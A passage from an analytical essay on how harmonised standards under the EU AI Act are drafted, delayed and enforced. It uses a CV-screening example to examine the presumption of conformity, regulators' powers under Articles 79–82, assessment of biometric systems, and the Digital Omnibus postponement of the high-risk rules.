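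The Commission checks standards more thoroughly than Shrishak could have known in 2023, but it mainly checks whether they match the law. Where the law requires only an "acceptable" risk, many different standards would match. The Commission considers that it has no power to interfere with technical content as long as the drafters follow the legal requirements. When it described its in-house expertise to the Ombudsman, it mentioned AI and standardisation, but not fundamental rights. It also told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The membership list shows only which national body appointed each person, not who employs them, so conflicts of interest are difficult to monitor.

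Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after it is cited. Gornet describes France's 2014 objection to a standard for measuring how much mobile phone radiation the body absorbs. The standard allowed testers to hold the phone up to 25 millimetres from the body, although people usually carry it within five. The Commission then published a warning alongside the standard's reference. As far as Gornet knows, nobody has used the procedure over fundamental rights, where measurement can't settle the dispute.

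### Proposed remedies

Shrishak's 2023 comment raised the problem without proposing a solution. Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests. It models these proposals on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Commission rejected that model because members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and such a rule would exclude the companies that build AI systems, whose knowledge the drafters need. That is a good reason to let these companies take part, but not to keep their names secret. The Commission added that it would have to assess how disclosure affects CEN and CENELEC's business model. They earn money by selling standards, and publishing a list of participants and their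 employers would hardly reduce sales.

Other proposals address the national standards bodies. One European Commission document describes a plan for these bodies and member states to review each other's practice in involving civil society and small firms. This would involve the bodies that vote on standards, but exchanging good practice does not oblige anyone to change. The European consumer organisation BEUC calls for legislation in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024).

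The most far-reaching idea is a "twin track" under which the Commission would preside over the drafting. This would put a public authority in charge and reduce the influence of the drafters' commercial incentives. It would probably require a change to the 2012 regulation, which was already under revision in 2025, and far more staff than the dozen officials who reviewed the drafts that year. It would also make the interference that Hennessy and Mügge warn about visible, so people could at least hold the Commission responsible for it. But Commission officials would then choose between 75% and 80% in the hiring example, a decision the legislators avoided by writing "acceptable" into the Act.

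## What do standards, and their delay, mean for enforcement?

Suppose the drafters of a bias standard choose the 75% threshold, so the tool in the hiring example just passes at 76%. A regulator may still think the gap is too wide. Shrishak claims that the standards are "as important as the AI Act itself", and a good way to test this is to look at what the regulator can do in that situation.

Article 43 of the 2024 text leaves the conformity assessment of hiring tools to the provider, so no regulator examines a tool before it goes on sale. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, whether or not a standard exists.

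A cited standard matters later, when somebody challenges the tool. If the provider hasn't followed one, Article 16 obliges it to demonstrate conformity when a regulator makes a reasoned request, so it has to explain why it considers 76% acceptable. A provider that has followed one can reply that it passed a test the Commission has accepted. The regulator must then show that the tool breaks the Act anyway. Since the Act requires only that risk be "acceptable", the regulator would in effect be arguing that the standard is a wrong interpretation of the law.

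There may also be too little evidence. In the example, each group had 100 applicants, and the tool shortlisted 38% of those who took parental leave and 50% of the others. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance alone would still produce a gap of 12 points or more about 9% of the time, which is above the 5% that statisticians conventionally allow. With 500 applicants in each group and the same percentages, the figure falls to about 0.01%. With only 100 in each group, whoever carries the burden of proof will probably lose. The regulator can demand the provider's documentation and test data, but employers hold most of the records of real applicants, and it might have to collect them from several. It would then still have to show that the gap is unacceptable, as well as not due to chance.

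### What limits the presumption?

The presumption of conformity has no effect outside the AI Act. A rejected job applicant can still sue the employer under EU equality law. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. A certificate of conformity with an AI standard might help the employer's defence, but no court has to accept it as sufficient proof.

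Within the Act, Shrishak's claim is currently limited most by how few requirements the standards cover. The Commission has cited only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC describe as one of the first building blocks of a larger set. For the CV tool's other requirements, the claim is a prediction about standards that do not exist yet.

Once standards exist, a regulator can still act against a tool that meets them. It can try to show a breach under Article 79 and order the provider to correct or withdraw the product. When it notifies the Commission, it must say whether the fault lies in a harmonised standard. If the Commission agrees that it does, Article 81 requires it to start the procedure for objecting to the standard, which France used over mobile phone radiation. The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. A well-documented case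 against one hiring tool could therefore change the rule for all such tools, though companies would keep the benefit of the old standard during the procedure.

Article 82 provides a more direct route by letting a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, order measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority therefore doesn't need to rebut the presumption of conformity. It must consult the national body responsible for fundamental rights, and the Commission reviews whether the measure was justified.

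ICCL's *Submission to the Irish Government on AI Act Implementation* (2024), which Shrishak signed, cites this provision to argue that fundamental-rights bodies can identify risks in systems "initially deemed to be compliant" and can require companies to correct them. The second claim overstates those bodies' powers. They can obtain documentation and ask for a test of the system, but under Article 82 the market surveillance authority orders the correction. Still, the submission usefully qualifies his 2023 comment, which left the impression that meeting a standard is enough.

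The presumption of conformity is weak on paper. It can fail in four or five ways, one of which doesn't require a breach. But each depends on a regulator that notices the problem, gathers the data and is willing to defend its decision in Brussels.

### Could the Commission write the rules itself?

Article 41 of the 2024 Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, technical rules of its own that give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. It may do so if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deliver standards that "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". The last condition closely matches Shrishak's objection.

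However, the Commission may use Article 41 only if it has not already cited a standard covering the same requirement and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. If it cites a weak standard on bias and later wants to adopt a better rule, it would first have to withdraw the citation. The fundamental-rights ground is therefore useful mainly when an official has read a draft standard and decided to reject it.

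The Commission has been able to cite lateness as a ground since the end of August 2025, when the standards bodies missed their second deadline. It is debatable whether the other condition is met, because there has always been a new timetable under which standards were due soon. The Commission would also have to find people to write the specifications. According to ETUC, Commission officials told JTC 21 in November 2025 that a shortage of technical expertise had largely caused the delays, and that shortage would remain if the Commission took over the drafting.

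EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed revising the general rules on standardisation in October 2026. The new Standardisation Regulation would set clearer deadlines and clarify the use of common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure". It would also let interim documents support conformity while a full standard is being prepared, and give free access to standards developed under EU law. The Commission estimates that the average standard would take four years instead of six. Parliament and the Council still have to agree, so the proposal may come too late for most of the AI standards.

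### Why biometric systems are different

For hiring tools, a missing standard changes the argument but not the assessor. For biometric systems it changes the assessor too.

Under Article 43 of the 2024 text, the provider of face-recognition software that picks out banned fans at a stadium entrance may assess the system itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If these don't exist, or if the provider has applied only part of them, a notified body must examine the quality management system and technical documentation before sale. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. If the system is for the police, or for immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority carries out the examination instead.

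If the rules applied today, the stadium company could not assess its own software, because only a quality management standard has been cited. Once the remaining standards arrived, it would no longer need an outside assessment. Anyone who shares Shrishak's doubts about the standards bodies should find this the most troubling part of the system, because here a standard replaces an independent check as well as shifting the burden of proof. The delay therefore makes the law stricter for these systems until the standards are finished.

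It will be stricter in practice only if there are notified bodies to do the assessments. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo writes that bodies able to assess products under both the AI Act and other EU laws remain scarce. She is writing about AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, but a stadium company looking for an assessor could easily have the same problem.

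The Digital Omnibus is meant to ease the shortage for regulated products. It changes Article 43 so that bodies already approved under a product law may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months after the Omnibus entered into force. The recitals explaining this change are in the agreed text, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026). Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the date of entry into force as 27 July 2026, so the period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the rules for such products apply. The bodies can apply for full approval in the meantime, and many will have to.

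The recitals also confirm that some manufacturers can avoid outside assessment. If a product law lets them choose a procedure based on harmonised standards, they keep that choice when they build high-risk AI into the product. The 2024 text allows this only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering the AI Act's own requirements, so these manufacturers are waiting for JTC 21's standards too.

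### Who would bring the case?

Law Society Gazette's *More resources needed for AI regulators* (2025) reports an ICCL survey of the nine Irish authorities that were to receive powers under the Act to protect fundamental rights. Seven replied. None of them had received extra resources or any sign that they would soon, and the government had told some that it did not intend to provide any. Shrishak warned that bodies like the Ombudsman for Children "could find themselves unable to protect people from AI-related harms". As far as ICCL knew, only the Data Protection Commission had the necessary technical knowledge of AI.

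This is a small survey of one country by an organisation that campaigns for better-funded regulators, and it describes the situation in July 2025, more than a year before the powers were due to begin. It covers the rights bodies, but only the market surveillance authorities can withdraw a product, and Ireland had not yet named those for high-risk systems. Still, the finding is hard to dismiss because the rights bodies were reporting on their own budgets.

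A lack of technical staff also changes how one should read the legal limits on the presumption of conformity. An authority without data scientists can't collect 1,000 applications from several employers and test a shortlisting tool, but it can check whether the company has a file showing that it followed the standard. The standard helps such an authority by turning an open question about "acceptable" risk into something a generalist can inspect in a day. But the authority will hardly ever ask whether the standard was good enough, which every limit on the presumption requires, so Shrishak's claim is more accurate the weaker the regulator is.

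In the 2024 submission, Shrishak asked for market surveillance authorities with an "investigative and sceptical" culture and a pool of experts independent of the companies. RTÉ's *Call for national AI office to be independent of government*, a preview of a parliamentary hearing in October 2025, says that he and ICCL's director would call for an AI office with its own budget, a commissioner and enough technical experts. None of these statements addresses the late standards, so they don't show whether he supported or opposed the postponement that followed.

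### How the deadline moved

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed both of the Commission's deadlines. The second, August 2025, was unrealistic from the start. The Commission set it in a new request in June 2025, two months after Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* reported that CEN and CENELEC expected the work to extend into 2026.

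| Date | Event | Standards then due or expected |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission issues its first request | April 2025 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC announce a delay | During 2026 |
| June 2025 | The Commission issues its second request | August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures | End of 2026 |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 | The others are still in development |

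The exceptional measures were an attempt to catch up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry.

The statement also says that if the enquiry goes well and the final vote is skipped, JTC 21 will address the comments in the next version of the standard, which it starts to prepare after publishing the first. This matters a great deal for groups outside the committee, because the drafts are confidential until the enquiry. Suppose a consumer organisation notices then that the bias standard never tests for parental leave. Even if everyone agreed that the organisation was right, companies could still follow the first version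 and claim the presumption until a second one replaced it.

*Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that several members of JTC 21 also objected, warning of serious unintended consequences, and that critics thought a smaller drafting group would weaken consensus. The fast-tracked drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the topics on which the committee had found it hardest to agree. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. That is true, but an enquiry is less useful if the responses have to wait for the next edition. Choosing "already-active" experts also favours people whose employers can spare them, which again raises Shrishak's worry about incentives.

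The measures have not produced the standards on time. In December 2025 ETUC's newsletter gave 23 January 2026 as the expected start of the enquiry on logging, transparency and human oversight, and 11 February for accuracy and robustness. The German standards body now gives January 2027 as the date for a draft from the same series. The drafters of the risk management standard were working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. The cybersecurity group was rewriting its draft because the Commission had found it would not qualify for citation. The documents on datasets and bias, which matter most for the CV tool, had not reached a working draft.

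Some of this delay results from better supervision. The Commission told the committee that it would assess every requested standard before the enquiry, so it can now catch a defect like the one in the cybersecurity draft while the experts can still fix it.

### Should the law wait for the standards?

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply on 2 August 2026, to the availability of standards or other aids to compliance. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) explains that once the Commission confirmed these were available, the rules would apply six months later to uses such as hiring and twelve months later to AI in regulated products. Even if the standards never came, the rules would apply by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

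This would have given the standards a power that even Shrishak had not attributed to them, because they would have influenced when companies had to comply with the Act as well as how. Companies with employees on the committee would have had a reason to let the work drag on, at least until the final dates. The adopted law applies the rules on those dates whether or not the standards are ready. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, had asked for fixed dates too, presumably because its members can plan for them.

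Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The European Union wrote in the recitals that compliance had become more burdensome than expected, partly because of the delayed standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

Industry's case for postponement was strongest for small companies. SMEunited, which represents them, said small companies must be able to rely on standards and official guidance before the rules apply. Otherwise, a firm of ten people might have to guess how to comply. Two telecommunications associations went further and wanted a full year between the standards being ready and the rules applying. Niestadt reports that the Commission expected the later dates to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, although it did no separate impact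 assessment because it considered the changes technical.

NGOs disputed the need for new dates. Shortly before the proposal appeared, civil-society groups and trade unions called for a halt to any attempt to reopen the Act, and the consumer organisation BEUC later criticised the delay along with several other changes. They had partial success on registration. The Commission had wanted to exempt providers from registering tools they judged not to be high-risk, but the legislators kept a simplified registration, so a regulator can still find out that such a tool exists and ask to see the provider's reasoning.

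Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of companies, also criticises the postponement, because a provider who had no standard to follow in August 2026 may still have none when the new date arrives. EN 18286 suggests that she could be right, since it took about a year to go from the draft for public enquiry to citation. A draft that reaches the enquiry in January 2027 and moves at the same speed would be cited in January 2028, a month after the rules for hiring tools begin. The fast track could shorten that time, but the Commission's checks could add to it.

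The case for some delay was reasonable in mid-2026, when no standard was citable and many regulators weren't in place. But the delay burdens people who had no part in causing it. For another sixteen months, an applicant rejected by a CV-screening tool has no assurance under the Act that anyone checked the tool's data or gave a recruiter the means to overrule it. Some applicants will wait much longer, because the 2024 Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, until their design changes significantly. If that cut-off moves with the new date, a company that sells its tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may never have to meet the requirements, even if a standard is available.
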